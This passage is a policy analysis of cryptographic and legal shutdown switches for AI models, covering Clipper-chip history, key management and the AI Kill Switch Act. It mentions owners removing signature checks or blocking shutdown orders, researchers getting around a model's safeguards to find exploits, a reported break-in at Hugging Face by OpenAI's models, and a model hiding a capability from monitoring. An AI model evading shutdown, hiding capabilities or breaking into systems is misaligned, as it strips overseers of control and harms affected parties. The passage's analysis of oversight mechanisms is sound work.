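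In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported that users could defeat this check. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. The prototype card he tested could check a block in about 38 milliseconds, so finding one that passed took around 42 minutes on average, which was practical for email but too long to wait for a phone call to connect. The receiving chip then accepted the message, but an investigator who opened the block found only nonsense.

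Blaze made the government's access useless by getting around the part that enforced it, without breaking the chip's encryption or stealing anything from the two agencies. The owner of a downloaded model can similarly delete a signature check. Clipper's designers were in a stronger position than the developer of an open model, because they had put the system in tamper-resistant hardware and the check happened in the other person's device. The owner of a downloaded model usually controls everything around it.

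Few people outside the government bought phones with the chip, and the programme was effectively over by 1996. A longer checksum would have stopped Blaze's attack, but people could still have encrypted their messages with other software first, and it would not have convinced them to trust the two agencies.

### The argument over built-in access

In 2015, when governments were again asking for access to encrypted data, fifteen computer security specialists, including Blaze, set out the general case against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues). They objected that keeping keys for investigators would undo the privacy protection that some secure systems provide by destroying each key after use. Two of their other objections also apply to shutdown switches. An access mechanism makes a system more complicated, which creates more opportunities for mistakes, and its keys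 become a very attractive target.

They also raise the question of which governments would get access, because people use the same products everywhere. The developer of a model with a shutdown key would face the same question as soon as a second country demanded a key. If 20 governments each held a key that worked alone, someone who stole any one key could halt every copy.

Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges had wiretapping features that the manufacturer had built for the police. Around 2004, intruders turned these features on and used them to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

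People who favour access reply that the risk is manageable. William Barr, then the US attorney general, argued in a 2019 speech that no product is perfectly secure, and that a slightly higher risk can be worth accepting if it helps the police stop serious crimes. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed a narrower method in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). A messaging company would quietly add an investigator to a particular conversation, without needing a master key. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, pointed out that phone makers already guard the powerful keys they use to sign software updates, and argued that they could guard a key for unlocking phones in the same way.

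Critics of Ozzie's idea answered that companies sign updates fairly rarely, whereas police forces would want phones unlocked every day, and frequent use gives thieves and corrupt employees more chances. His argument works better for a shutdown key, which might stay in a vault for years. A stolen shutdown key doesn't reveal anybody's private messages, but it could halt thousands of copies at once, including some that hospitals or power companies depend on. A key that lifts refusals is more like one for unlocking phones, because many people would use it regularly and nobody could undo a leak.

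### A public key that nobody can replace

Someone might steal the private key or find a way to forge signatures without it. A company would normally respond by issuing a new pair of keys and telling every device to stop trusting the old one, but a developer can't do this with a public key fixed in published weights. The attacker could halt any copy that still had the switch, and cooperative owners could protect themselves only by blocking shutdown orders or removing the switch.

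Replacing a key is hard even when devices are designed to allow it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, planned to replace that system's most important signing key in October 2017. It postponed the change for a year after finding signs that a significant number of machines had not picked up the new key.

A developer can reduce the damage from a stolen key by using two levels of key, as The Update Framework does for software. The model would contain only the public half of a root key, whose private half stays offline. Once a month, the holders of the root key would sign a certificate for a working key, and each shutdown order would include the current certificate. If someone stole the working key, honest owners would be at risk only until the certificate expired. The root key would still have to last as long as anyone used the model.

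These controls also depend on the mathematics behind their signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the methods, so a developer who has already released a model with a signature checker can't tell from the statement whether the checker is affected.

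The two companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards comes from Dilithium, the scheme that Ngo and colleagues connected to an image classifier, so a switch built that way would seem safe for now. Because both companies control their own systems, they were able to bring forward their move to the new standards to the first half of 2027.

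A developer could also build in two root keys that use different kinds of mathematics and require a signature from each, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. But the switch would stop working if the holders lost either key.

### How the government stopped two hosted models

The US government's clearest success so far in stopping an AI model came through export controls, not a cryptographic key. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

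The order worked because Anthropic hosted both models. It could not have withdrawn copies that people had already downloaded.

The controls applied only to foreign nationals, whom Anthropic couldn't reliably identify. The key holder could have limited a signed shutdown order to foreign users, but a copy of the model can't identify them either.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to give the government a clearer power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report serious incidents. The bill doesn't mention cryptographic keys. The government would make the decision, the company would operate the switch, and a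 court could review the order afterwards:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a serious incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and records, and notifies users where it can.
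4. The department checks that the company has complied, for example by inspecting its premises.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but has to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that broke the general rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

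The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. A company falls under it only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These conditions leave most downloaded copies out:

- A developer that only publishes weights doesn't offer a hosted service, so the bill doesn't apply to it.
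- A large company that publishes a model and also hosts it may be covered. It could shut down its own service, but not other people's copies.
- A cloud company that hosts somebody else's open model could be covered too, if it earned enough from that model.
- A person who runs a downloaded copy on his own machine is not covered.

In the second case, the bill doesn't make clear whether shutting down the "technology" means every copy or only the ones the company runs. If it means every copy, publishing the weights of a covered model would probably put a company in breach, because nobody has yet built a switch that works on all copies.

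The government could widen the rules later, because each year the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems and consider how developers make their weights available. But a wider definition wouldn't give a developer any new way to reach a copy. Lieu seems to be thinking mainly of hosted models. In an August interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

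### The case for the bill and against it

The bill's sponsors argue that no law requires the companies with the most powerful models to be able to stop them. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites the recent break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the recent withdrawal of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

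Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would turn off, and when that would be justified. Stan (2026) worries in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the administration in power would decide. Each new president could appoint a Secretary with a different idea of what counts as an emergency.

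The bill specifies who decides, and its right of appeal offers some protection, though only after the company has obeyed. It is weakest on when the government can act. One type of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but others have no minimum. For instance, a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system counts even if nobody is harmed. An administration looking for an excuse to act could probably find one, although its response would have to be proportionate.

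The emergency power may not cover either incident the sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident has to happen outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that isn't clearly an incident under the bill unless somebody has used the workaround to cause harm.

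In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse and he would have to introduce it again. His position will then be stronger, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) notes that President Trump promised before the midterms to veto Democratic legislation, but also describes AI as one of the few areas where both parties might agree.

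### California's plan

California is considering a shutdown power of its own. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), asked experts to consider a shutdown switch. The order didn't require companies to build one. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

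The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would require companies to develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would step in when a company refused to contain a system itself (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). The report behind the plan describes several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

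None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to move quickly. A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could interfere. As introduced, it would stop states from adding some kinds of obligations for AI developers, but one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

Two earlier California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, did not require developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies. The final text of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, a version of the later bill, SB 53, only required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. If legislators now write the duty the same way, a developer could satisfy it by turning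 off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. If they extend it to all copies, a developer would have to build a working switch before publishing a large model or keep the weights private.
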